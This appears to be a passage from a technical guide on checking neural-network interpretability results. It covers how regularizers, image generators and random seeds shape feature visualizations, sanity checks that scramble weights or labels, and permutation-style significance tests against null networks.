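If the unit has equal weights for frequency 1 and frequency 10, the picture shows frequency 10 a hundred times more weakly. Even if the weights are random, with the same typical size at every frequency, so that the filter looks like static, the picture will still consist mainly of a few broad waves. It will look like soft clouds, in which people readily see faces and animals. The filter determines where the clouds lie, but their softness comes entirely from the penalty.

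In the formula, λ divides every X_k equally, so a stronger penalty only lowers the contrast. Software usually rescales the contrast before displaying an image, so the picture would look the same at every strength, and someone who varied only the strength would conclude that the clouds were a robust result. Changing the penalty to the plain sum of squares, (λ/2) Σ |X_k|², shows that the clouds came from the type of penalty, because the optimum becomes X_k = W_k/λ and the picture looks like static again. Real units are not linear, so the strength usually does affect their pictures, but varying it alone can still miss this kind of artifact.

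### Optimizing waves instead of pixels

Olah and colleagues made most of their pictures by adjusting the waves that make up an image instead of its pixels, using a representation called a decorrelated Fourier basis. They scaled the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy, and separated the colours in a similar way, since the red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together. In photographs, a wave's strength is roughly proportional to 1/|k|, where |k| is its spatial frequency, so after the scaling a step of a given size changes coarse waves more than fine ones.

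Changing the basis leaves the objective and its peaks the same, but the search may climb a different peak. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the new basis only speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer. Pictures made without it kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that those searches were just slow. But the new basis seemed to reduce fine patterns even with every other regularizer switched off.

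In the linear example, it does act as a regularizer. Write X_k = Z_k/|k|, where Z_k is the number that the optimizer adjusts. The gradient for Z_k is W_k/|k|, so after T plain gradient steps of size η from a blank image, Z_k = TηW_k/|k| and

X_k = TηW_k/|k|²

This is the same cloud as before, produced without a smoothness penalty. (Adam, the optimizer that Olah and colleagues used, rescales the steps, which makes the cloud somewhat less soft.) Someone who replaces the smoothness penalty with a Fourier basis and gets the same picture therefore learns very little. Random shifts are not fully independent of these methods either, because for a linear unit at one position, averaging the filter over many small shifts blurs it.

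"Faithful" is too strong a word for frequency penalties and transformations. Fel and colleagues use it on the grounds that these methods depend only on the network under study. The methods don't bring in objects from a second network, but the softness of the clouds doesn't depend on the network under study at all.

Other ways of representing the image have their own biases. In the deep image prior method, the optimizer adjusts the weights of an untrained convolutional network that outputs the image. *Image Modeling* (2026) explains that the structure of such a network favours natural-looking images even before any training. But if the optimization runs too long, the network also starts to reproduce noise.

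### MACO

Fel and colleagues found that the Fourier basis no longer worked well on some newer networks, however many transformations they added. They averaged the frequencies in pictures made for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, and found far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs have. Their solution, MACO (magnitude constrained optimization), fixes the strength of every frequency and lets the optimizer change only the phases.

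1. Compute the strength of each wave in a large set of photographs and take the average, r.
2. Choose a random phase φ for each wave.
3. Build the image from r and φ, crop it at random, add a little noise and feed it to the network.
4. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the phases, and move them a step in that direction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, 256 times in their experiments.

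In symbols, the method looks for

φ* = argmax average of f(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ})))

where F⁻¹ builds an image from its waves and the average is over the random crops and noise τ. There is no λ to tune, and the optimizer has half as many numbers to adjust. The choice of phases makes sense because outlines depend mainly on them, which is also why Einstein is so recognizable in averaged noise.

The drawback is that r is the same for every unit. Even the random starting phases give a cloudy image with the overall smoothness of a photograph, so the smoothness of a finished MACO picture is no evidence about the unit. Fel and colleagues acknowledge a related limit: MACO prevents a picture from departing from the frequencies of natural images, which may be necessary to reveal a spurious feature that a network relies on.

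The constraints also lowered the activation in one vision transformer, where MACO pictures reached an average class score of about 5. Removing the random crops raised the score to 8.2, and removing the added noise as well raised it to 11.7, but the pictures became less like real photographs of the class. The most natural picture is therefore not the most activating one, and the researcher's settings determine where between the two the result falls.

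### Image generators

A generator is a far stronger prior. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a network G trained to turn a list of numbers y, called a code, into a realistic image. They searched for the code that maximizes

f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

where ‖y‖ is the overall size of the code. Every candidate is an output of G, so the picture can contain only what G can draw. Suppose that a unit responds to a small curved edge, and that G nearly always draws whole objects. The optimizer will find an object with such an edge somewhere on it, and G will fill in the rest. If G had trained only on portraits, the edge would probably be part of a face.

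Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, measured how much the choice of generator matters by optimizing images for the same recording sites in macaque visual cortex with two generators. BigGAN produces realistic objects, while DeePSim mostly produces textures and can reproduce an arbitrary photograph much more faithfully. For one site, the DeePSim search ended at a brown curved surface and the BigGAN search at a bird-like creature on grass. The site fired about equally for both images, which shared a curved edge that formed the bird's neck in the BigGAN image. A researcher with only the BigGAN image could easily have reported that the site detects birds.

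Over 154 such pairs, pictures for the same site were only slightly more similar than pictures for different sites, with an average similarity of 0.414 against 0.397. Wang and Ponce also mapped which regions of each picture best predicted the firing. The two maps for the same site had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with a median close to zero for maps from different sites. So the sites affected the pictures mostly in small local patches, and the overall scene depended largely on the generator.

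Wang and Ponce's results for the primary visual cortex are an even stronger warning. This is the first cortical area to process what the eye sees, and its neurons respond to simple features such as edges. DeePSim raised the firing significantly in all ten sessions and BigGAN in none. Yet BigGAN's images for these ten sites would presumably still have shown objects, because it rarely produces an image without one. In the same comparison on units in artificial networks, DeePSim reached higher activations in every layer they tested, including the final layer that classifies objects.

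There is also good evidence that a network can override a generator. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their pictures reflected the neurons' preferences or the prior. They trained three networks to recognize 1,000 ordinary classes and, as 1,000 separate classes, altered photographs of the same subjects. For one network they cut each altered photograph into quarters and rearranged them, for another they swapped the colours, and for the third they blurred the images. They then visualized all three networks with the same generator, which had not been trained on such altered images. The pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail.

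This shows that the layout, colour and sharpness of the pictures can come from the network, but not that every object in them does. The generator drew human and animal faces badly, so the absence of a face from one of its pictures would mean little. Its pictures also got worse the more a network differed from the one the generator had learned from, so it is risky to compare two networks by how clear their pictures look. A generator whose codes came from an earlier layer typically produced repeated fragments instead of whole objects.

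*Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance* (2026) suggests that an optimizer can overcome a mismatched prior when it has an entire image to match. In one experiment, a generator trained only on bedrooms had to reconstruct a human face from a noisy image. The first attempts looked like a bedroom, with straight edges and boxes, but these faded and a face appeared. In feature visualization, the optimizer usually has only one number to raise, and an enormous variety of images will raise it, so the prior determines much more of the result.

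Some prior is needed, since leaving it out usually produces noise, but even a weak one can be informative. Yosinski and colleagues used only simple rules such as blurring, and got beetles with structure more than 100 pixels across. Blurring affects pixels that are close together, so it can't have arranged parts that far apart, and the arrangement very probably came from the network. This suggests choosing a prior that couldn't have supplied the structure in question. For example, a face that appears with a blur penalty is much stronger evidence of real structure than a face from a generator trained on portraits.

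### Several pictures of one unit

A structure may come from the network and still mislead, if it is only one of the things a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues deal with this by optimizing several pictures at once and adding a diversity term, which rewards differences between them. For each picture a, the program computes a table called a Gram matrix, G_a. Its entry for channels i and j is the activation of channel i times that of channel j, summed over all positions. The matrix records which channels are active together but not where, so it describes something like the picture's texture. The diversity term is

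C = − Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} (vec(G_a) · vec(G_b)) / (‖vec(G_a)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖)

where vec writes a matrix out as one long list. The fraction equals 1 when two pictures have the same texture in this sense, and falls as they become less alike. The minus sign means that raising C makes them differ.

Unit 143 in mixed4a, a middle layer of GoogLeNet, shows why this is useful. A single optimized picture has eyes and downward-curving edges, and looks like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some of the pictures have no eyes, and one has edges that curve upward, but they all show fur. Dataset examples broadly confirm that the unit responds to fur texture, and they include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur. Another unit's diverse pictures show cats, foxes and cars, which no single picture would have revealed.

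The diversity term can also add artifacts. Olah and colleagues warn that the pressure to be different can make unrelated things, such as eyes, appear, so the eyes in one of a set of diverse pictures may have nothing to do with the unit. A feature's disappearance is more informative. If a picture without eyes activates the dog-fur unit as strongly as a picture with them, the unit doesn't need eyes.

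### How to run the check

The following procedure puts these marks to use.

1. **Write down the structure that the claim depends on.** "Fur" and "two eyes above a nose" are specific enough for someone else to look for. "Animal-like" is not.
2. **Sweep the strength of each regularizer**, from zero until the picture fails. Szokalski and Modrzejewski mostly used four levels, for example weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 5.
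3. **Swap the type of regularizer.** Compare a frequency penalty, random transformations and fixed magnitudes, and try to include two methods that don't both favour smooth images. If the picture came from a generator, use a second one with different habits, as Wang and Ponce did.
4. **Change the image representation and the optimizer settings**, including the size of the image and the number of steps.
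5. **Repeat everything with at least five random seeds**, and use the same seeds on a few unrelated units. A shape that appears for all of them under one seed comes from the starting noise.
6. **Keep every output and its activation.** For each one, record whether the structure from step 1 is there, preferably without knowing which settings produced it.

Running these variations takes little compute. Four strengths, three types of regularizer, two representations and five seeds make 120 pictures per unit. Szokalski and Modrzejewski needed about a minute per picture on one data-centre GPU, so each unit would take about two hours.

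Step 4 matters because a search can level off without having found the only answer. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes generating pictures for a well-known classifier's output classes with up to 2,000 steps, by which point the objective had stopped improving. Enlarging the image 3.5 times and running five times as many steps gave quite different results, with detailed, colourful objects spread over a grey background. Both settings changed at once, so we can't tell which was responsible. More steps can also introduce artifacts. Szokalski and Modrzejewski got clean pictures after 100 steps, but fine-grained artifacts after 1,000 or 2,000.

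Their sweep is the most thorough recent one, though they judged the results by eye on about six channels and six sparse-autoencoder features, because there is no accepted measure of a picture's interpretability. It shows that no setting is neutral, since mild total variation improved most of the raw channels but washed out most of the sparse-autoencoder features. Görgün and colleagues also vary two penalty weights on one network. In an older sweep, Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of four regularizers and kept four combinations. Among the resulting pictures for the class "gorilla", some have fine detail and others only broad shapes, and some fill the frame while others show sparse outlines. They preferred one combination but advise looking at all four. This is good advice, because a reader who sees only the preferred one can't tell which of its properties come from the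 settings.

### When a structure survives

One of Szokalski and Modrzejewski's features is a good example of survival. A cable replaced its crowd-like texture under each of three changes: stronger random transformations, a penalty on values outside the generator's normal range, and a penalty that kept the average and spread of the values normal. These changes work in different ways, so the cable is unlikely to be an artifact of any one of them.

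But all these runs began from an image in which the researchers had already amplified the same feature. If that image contained a trace of a cable, the cable could have appeared under all three changes for that reason. To avoid this, the researchers chose an amplification low enough that the optimizer would not merely reproduce the starting image, but at one setting for another feature they still got plain pictures that resembled it. To rule this out for the cable, they would have to start from something else, but with their method random noise led only to more noise.

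Shared biases like this are common. A smoothness penalty, a Fourier basis and random shifts can all favour broad shapes. Two generators may also have the same training data. BigGAN and DeePSim, for example, were both trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. If a pattern survives a change of method, its survival is therefore evidence only that the ingredients that changed did not cause it, and a careful report lists those ingredients.

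A structure that disappears when the settings change may still be real. The crowd-like texture and the cable might both activate the feature, in which case the settings only determined which one the search reached. The visualization of a unit that responds to both cats and cars will likewise vary with the random seed. In such cases, reporting both results with their activations is better than treating the less attractive one as a failure.

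Changing the regularizer, generator or seed doesn't change the network, so any patterns that its architecture favours regardless of training can survive all of these changes.

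## Repeat the method on networks with scrambled weights or labels

Researchers can look for patterns that come from the architecture by applying the same method to a network of the same design that has learned nothing, or that has learned from wrong labels, and checking whether the same structure appears. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and researchers still use them. The paper and most later work applied the tests to saliency maps, so they need some adaptation for feature visualization.

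### The two tests

The first test scrambles the weights.

1. Make a saliency map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and make the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, keeping the upper layers scrambled, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the first.

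Adebayo and colleagues also scrambled one layer at a time and left the others as trained, to see which layers each kind of map depends on.

The second test scrambles the labels.

1. Shuffle the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shoe may carry the label "shirt".
2. Train a network of the same design on them until it gets more than 95% of the training images right. It can do this only by memorizing, and on new images it does no better than guessing.
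3. Make maps for the same images with this network and with one trained on the true labels, and compare them.

Suppose someone randomly reassigns the diagnoses in a collection of CT scans and trains a network on the scrambled data. If its saliency maps match those from a network trained on the correct diagnoses, the maps can't explain how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps. They also used small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). They ran the label test only on these small networks.

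They compared maps in four ways. Two used Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels by importance (1 for the same order, about 0 for unrelated orders). A pixel can count for or against a class, so they calculated this once with the signs and once without. The third, SSIM, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches in the two maps. The fourth compares the directions of the maps' edges.

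### Which maps changed

The plain gradient map, which Simonyan and colleagues introduced, and GradCAM both changed substantially in the two tests. GradCAM is a coarse map that combines the channels of the last convolutional layer according to how strongly each affects the class score.

The maps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM barely changed in the weight test. Guided Backprop computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the layers, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided GradCAM is the product of Guided Backprop and GradCAM. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues used a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. The Guided Backprop map for one X-ray was virtually indistinguishable from the map they got after replacing every weight with a random number. In the label test, the Guided Backprop maps changed visibly, but they still marked most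 of the digit and would have looked plausible on their own.

The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the signs of the values were kept. This method averages the gradient over versions of the image that range from black to full brightness, then multiplies the average by the image. After several steps of scrambling, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map. The rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored, but with signs it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline persisted because of the multiplication. A black pixel gets a value of zero whatever the weights are, so a bright digit on a black background shows up even if the gradient is random. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly replied in 2018 that integrated gradients passes if one keeps the signs. That is correct, but many published maps drop the signs and therefore show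 mainly the photograph.

These results are from 2018 and cover a few networks. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) repeated the weight test on ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. Guided Backprop failed again, and so did a stricter variant called RectGrad. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports moderate to high changes for a range of other methods, on networks that include vision transformers.

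### Why random weights can draw edges

The maps that failed looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained network. Adebayo and colleagues show how this can happen in a network with one layer. It slides a 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, sets negative results to zero (a function called ReLU, which most image networks use) and adds up the rest. Let a_ij be 1 where the filter's result is positive and 0 where it is negative. The gradient of the output S at pixel x_ij is then

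∂S/∂x_ij = Σ_k Σ_m a_{i+k, j+m} w_km

where w_km are the filter weights and k and m each run from −1 to 1. In words, it is the sum of the filter weights over the active neighbours. In a flat region the neighbours are all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge only some are active, and the sum changes.

A single row of pixels with brightness 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 4 shows this. Let the filter take twice the pixel on the left, minus the pixel itself, minus half the pixel on the right. The result is 0.5 in the dark part and 2 in the bright part. Both are positive, so the gradient in both parts is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. At the last dark pixel and the first bright one, the results are −1 and −4, so ReLU sets both to zero. The gradients from the second pixel to the seventh are 0.5, −1.5, −0.5, 2, 1, 0.5. The map is flat except around the edge, as it would be with nearly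 any filter weights.

Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar happens in deep networks. This effect can't be the whole explanation, because the plain gradient highlights edges in this example but passed the test in Inception v3. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a theoretical analysis from the same year by Weili Nie, Yang Zhang and Ankit Patel, who found that Guided Backprop partly reconstructs the input image, and that under certain conditions it does so even with random weights.

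### The choice of images and network

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the 2018 results may have been due to the choice of test images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a trained network should respond to it, and a random network will too. Their saliency maps can therefore agree even if the saliency method works perfectly. Many ImageNet photographs also show one centred object.

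They describe this as confounding, since the task determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher tests it on. Their remedy is to average over several tasks in which the same image could occur:

Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(t | x)

Here S(x; M) is the saliency map for image x from network M, M_t is a network trained on task t, and M′ is an untrained network. If Λ(x) is not zero, the map depends on learning.

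For one such task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognize which digits were incomplete. For a complete digit, this network's Guided Backprop map clearly differed from a random network's. For another task, they paired ImageNet photographs and let only one of the two determine the label. In a pair where an espresso determined the label and a baboon did not, Guided Backprop marked only the espresso in the trained network but both objects in a random one.

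So Guided Backprop can reflect what a network has learned, and the 2018 results don't justify rejecting it for every purpose. But the map of the bone X-ray looked the same with random weights, so it gave no information about what that network had learned. Yona and Greenfeld's examples don't change that, however well the method works on other images. Anyone who relies on a picture should run the test on the network and the kind of images the claim is about.

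The result of this test depends on the network as much as on the images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested three object-detection networks and scored by eye how much the maps changed. Guided Backprop scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU, so on that network Guided Backprop is the same as the plain gradient.

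### Scrambling from the top down

The most thorough criticism is *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, by Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022). It begins with a conflict between two tests. Blurring the regions that a map marks as most important should lower the network's score for the class. Guided Backprop did much better on this test than the plain gradient or integrated gradients, although it does worst on the test that scrambles the weights.

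Part of their explanation is that scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers as trained until the last steps. If those layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, no higher layer can either, so a correct map will leave the grass blank before and after the higher layers are scrambled. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose two equal-sized groups of activations feed into a neuron with new random weights, and the stronger group's activations are at least ten times as large as the weaker group's. When the stronger group's total contribution is positive, their theorem gives the weaker group at most about a 3% chance of matching it. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones. The network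 was still doing much the same thing, so its maps should not have changed much.

*FedXCrop* (2026) scrambled the weights of a crop-disease classifier to test SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. After the final classification stage and the block beneath it were scrambled, the maps still had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the originals. *FedXCrop* treats this as a partial failure and attributes much of the map to simple image structure. But the correlation fell to 0.32 when the scrambling reached the next group of blocks, and structure that came only from the image should have survived. Much of the map probably depended on what those blocks had learned, as Binder and colleagues would predict. With every weight scrambled, the correlation was 0.26, so the image may account for a smaller part.

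Their other objection is that the similarity measures favour noise. The part of SSIM that compares patterns is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps in a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a method returns fresh random noise each time, the covariance is about zero and so is the score, which counts as a perfect pass. Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration illustrates this. They compared real gradient maps with random ones to confirm that unrelated maps score near zero, and got an average SSIM of 0.0003. Gradient maps are themselves noisy, so part of their success in the test may come from the noise.

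Other measures can fail in the opposite direction, staying high even when the maps have changed. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' tests on Faster R-CNN, SSIM remained high because both maps contained a checkerboard, although the grid had moved. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that one kind of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after complete scrambling. But only 10.9% of the patches it ranked in the top tenth were the same as before, and chance would give about 10%. Cosine similarity is always high between two smooth maps with no negative values, so it would have led to the wrong conclusion.

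Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether scrambling has an effect, but can't rank the methods that pass. Their argument about the lower layers applies mainly to partial scrambling, so it doesn't justify a map that stays the same when every weight is random. Researchers have largely accepted this more limited use of the test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the weight test as a complementary diagnostic, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls both tests necessary but not sufficient.

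### Structured pictures from untrained networks

In saliency maps, the structure that survives scrambling often comes from the photograph. Some untrained units also produce orderly pictures in feature visualizations that start from noise, where there is no photograph to supply the structure.

Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, prove this for a simple unit that applies one filter at every position, squares the results and adds them up. With the image written as waves of strength X_k and the filter as waves of strength F_k, the activation is proportional to

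Σ |F_k|² |X_k|²

If the total Σ |X_k|² is fixed, the best image puts all of it into the single wave with the largest |F_k|, even if that value is only slightly larger than the others. The image is then a set of regular stripes, although the filter looks like static. (This is exact if the filter wraps around the edges of the image, and nearly true otherwise.) Jarrett and colleagues had already found such stripes in 2009 by running a gradient search on untrained units. People also expect stripes from a learned edge detector, so a striped picture of an early unit is poor evidence of learning.

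Even untrained networks can contain neurons that respond selectively to faces. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights 100 times and looked for neurons in the fifth layer that responded more to faces than to hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. They found an average of about 250 among 43,264. Their threshold was p < 0.001, uncorrected for multiple comparisons, so chance alone would produce at most about 43. The selected neurons also responded more strongly to new sets of faces.

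They then made pictures of these neurons' preferred inputs in two ways. The first used an image generator trained on ImageNet, which could have supplied the faces. The second combined bright and dark blobs at random positions, weighting each by how strongly the neuron responded to it. The blobs contain no faces, but the resulting pictures also had a face-like layout. These pictures correlated with real faces more than the pictures for other object-selective neurons did, though the difference was small for some groups.

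The neurons do respond more to faces, so this face-like layout isn't an artifact in the way a checkerboard is, but it isn't evidence of learning.

Other experiments with random weights are easier to misread. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) reconstructed photographs better from the activations of an untrained network than from those of a trained one. They also produced convincing textures, and *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) did so with a single random layer. But in these experiments the optimizer had to match many measurements taken from a real image, so the structure came from that image. The results show that random layers preserve a lot of information about an image, but not that maximizing one random unit would produce a photograph.

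### Which layers to scramble

A unit's activation depends only on its own incoming weights and the layers below it. If someone visualizes a unit in a middle layer and scrambles the network from the top down, the picture won't change until the scrambling reaches that layer, which could look like a failure of the method. The scrambling should therefore start at the unit's own layer, and the meaning of the result depends on how far down the scrambling goes.

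| What is random | What the network has still learned | If the same kind of structure comes back |
|---|---|---|
| The unit's own incoming weights | Everything in the layers below | It isn't specific to this unit |
| The unit's layer and all layers below it | Nothing | It doesn't require training |
| The training labels | Patterns in the images, and the memorized labels | It doesn't depend on the correct labels |

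Scrambling only the unit's own weights helps check claims about a single unit. This turns the unit into a random mixture of learned features, and Olah and colleagues found that some random directions give interpretable pictures. If fur appears for many such mixtures, fur in one unit's picture is weak evidence about that unit.

*Feature Accentuation (2024)* is a rare published example of the weight test on a form of feature visualization. Its method changes a photograph to raise a class score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The researchers optimized a photograph of a junco, a small bird, for four bird classes. The photograph changed toward the chosen bird with the trained network, but toward seemingly random things with a few layers scrambled. It no longer changed with more layers scrambled, because the penalty had become too strong relative to the activation.

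This control is faulty if scrambling changes the scale of the activations. If scrambling multiplies the activation f(x) by c, the optimizer maximizes c·f(x) − λR(x), which has the same solution as f(x) − (λ/c)R(x). With c = 0.01, the penalty λR(x) is in effect 100 times stronger. The scrambled network would then return a blank or blurry picture, and the trained network's picture would seem to pass the test. To avoid this, researchers can divide each unit's activation by its standard deviation over the same set of photographs in both networks. He et al. suspect a similar problem in an earlier attempt at texture synthesis, where a random network produced only white noise. They got textures from the same design after rescaling each layer's contribution.

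### What to compare

Saliency maps of the same photograph line up pixel by pixel, but two feature visualizations of the same unit usually don't, even without scrambling, so low pixel similarity after scrambling is uninformative. A change in the picture's subject isn't enough either. If the prior is a strong image generator, scrambling the network might change the picture from a dog to a teapot, but that wouldn't be evidence that the network had learned either one.

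It is better to write down the structure in advance, as when varying the regularizer, and check whether the scrambled networks produce it too. Channel 151 of a scrambled network shares only its position with channel 151 of the trained network, so the comparison should be between groups of units. The researcher makes pictures for, say, 50 units in the trained network and 50 in each of several scrambled ones, with the same settings, seeds and prior. Someone who doesn't know which network each picture came from then marks whether it shows the structure. The rates for the scrambled networks form a null distribution, the range of results to expect without learning.

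The scrambled networks need the same selection step as the real one. Baek and colleagues' face-like pictures came from about 0.6% of the neurons in the layer. Fifty neurons picked at random from an untrained network would probably include no such neurons, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that only training produces such pictures. A fair test compares a trained unit that responds strongly to faces with the most face-selective units in the untrained network.

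The label test takes more compute because it requires training a second network. Padmanabhan and colleagues ran it on a small set of marine debris images because training on their main dataset would have taken too long. The result may also be harder to interpret for feature visualization, because a network with shuffled labels still trains on real photographs, and its early layers may learn edges and textures from them.

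Removing one kind of image from the training set can give a clearer answer. Baek and colleagues trained networks on 500 ImageNet classes that contained no recognizable faces, and on ImageNet with extra faces added. The preferred images of the face-selective neurons lost their face-like layout after training without faces and showed it clearly after training with extra faces. The networks trained with extra faces had fewer face-selective neurons than the untrained networks, but the remaining ones were more selective. So the rough layout can arise without training, but the clear version in a trained network depends on the faces in its training set.

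## Choose a baseline and test the result statistically

Suppose fur appears in 30 of 50 pictures from a trained network and in 12 of 50 from a scrambled one. One scrambled network isn't enough to judge whether this difference is significant, because it doesn't show how much such counts vary between random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a significance test for this kind of question. The paper covers interpretability methods in general, mostly on language models, but the procedure works for feature visualization with little change.

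### From null networks to a p-value

1. Choose a statistic T, a number that is larger when the claimed structure is clearer. In the example, T is the number of pictures in which a rater sees fur without knowing which network they came from.
2. Run the whole method on the trained network and compute T.
3. Make B null models, which are comparison networks that lack the learned structure. Run the whole method on each and compute T again.
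4. Compute

p = (1 + number of null values at least as large as the trained network's value) / (B + 1)

If 2 of 99 null networks give 30 or more pictures with fur, then p = 3/100 = 0.03.

The formula works because, if the trained network were no different from the null networks, its value would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values, so it would land in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. The added 1s count the trained network itself. Without them, p could be zero, which a finite number of comparisons can't justify.

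With B null networks, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 null networks and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses the same formula with 999 randomized gene networks, for a minimum of 0.001. The test is valid for any B, but a small B makes it easier to miss a real effect. B must count networks rather than pictures, because fifty pictures from one null network share its weights and together supply only one value of T.

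### A random network that seems to detect sentiment

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests BERT, a language model, with every weight set at random. For 300 sentences from film reviews, the researchers averaged each layer's activations over the words and correlated the main axes of variation with whether the review was positive. Several correlations had p < 0.05. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations, also did better than guessing.

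They deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they expect that doing so would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network still turns different words into different activations. A probe can therefore learn which activations go with "awful" even though the network has learned nothing about reviews.

The larger test used 1,000 sentences and 100 randomly re-initialized copies of BERT. Sentiment probes on the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they didn't significantly beat probes on the random copies at any layer. The advantage grew in the later layers, so this doesn't prove that BERT learns nothing about sentiment. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

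A third test examined whether Pythia-160m, a small open language model, encodes where places are. Using the word vectors for place names before any layer had processed them, a probe explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing the vectors through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the end of the network, the difference between the trained and random layers was clearly significant. The researchers kept the trained word vectors in the null models, so this comparison isolates what the later layers add. If they had compared the trained model with guessing, location information already in the word vectors would have appeared to come from those layers.

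### Testing 512 channels at once

If none of a layer's 512 channels differs from the null networks, testing each at 0.05 will still produce about 0.05 × 512 ≈ 26 false positives, so a figure showing only channels that passed could consist entirely of false positives.

The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/512, or about 0.0001 per channel. With B null networks, p can't go below 1/(B + 1), so reaching this threshold takes at least 10,239 null networks. Szokalski and Modrzejewski needed a minute per picture. At that rate, just generating 512 pictures for each null network would take one GPU about ten years.

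Comparing each channel with the best channel in each null network is much cheaper:

1. In null network b, compute T for all 512 channels and keep only the largest value, M_b.
2. For each channel c of the trained network, compute p_c = (1 + number of M_b at least as large as T_c) / (B + 1).

If training made no difference, the trained network's highest channel score would be one more draw from the same distribution as the M_b. The chance that any channel passes falsely is therefore at most 5%, however many channels there are and however strongly they correlate. Nineteen null networks are enough, so the test takes about a week instead of ten years. The method also doesn't require pairing channels across networks.

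This threshold is high, so the test can miss weak effects. If the channels' scores were independent and followed a bell curve, a channel would have to score about 3.7 standard deviations above the null average to pass. To test only whether the layer as a whole is unusual, T can instead be the number of channels that exceed a score exceeded by 5% of null channels. Suppose 60 trained channels exceed it. Comparing 60 with the same count in each null network tests whether training produced more high-scoring channels. It doesn't show which of the 60 are due to training, and around 26 of them may be there by chance.

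### What each null model tests

How informative a p-value is depends on the null model used to compute it. Each null model below keeps some properties of the trained network and destroys others.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a trained network shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight re-initialized | The architecture | Training matters |
| One block of layers re-initialized | All the other learned weights | The result depends on what that block learned |
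| Activations rotated at random | All the information in the layer | The individual units matter, not just the layer as a whole |
| An early checkpoint, saved during training | Whatever the network learned first | The structure developed later in training |
| Networks trained on another task | The general effects of training | The structure is specific to this task |

How the weights are randomized can also matter. In an experiment on language models described below, random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than the model's initial weights did. A trained network may therefore beat the same network with its initial weights partly because its trained weights are larger.

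*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) calls the choice of null model "one of the most consequential decisions" in the work. To pass its strictest test, a result must exceed the 95th percentile for each of several kinds of null model. This prevents researchers from picking whichever null model is easiest to beat.

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, show how easy it can be to beat a bad null model. They studied networks that learn to solve a differential equation by reducing how much their output violates it. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and looked for features that followed a physical quantity, such as the steepness of a shock wave, across a grid of positions and times. An obvious null model shuffles the physical quantity across the grid points and recomputes its correlation with the feature. Every quantity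 they tried passed this test by more than five standard deviations.

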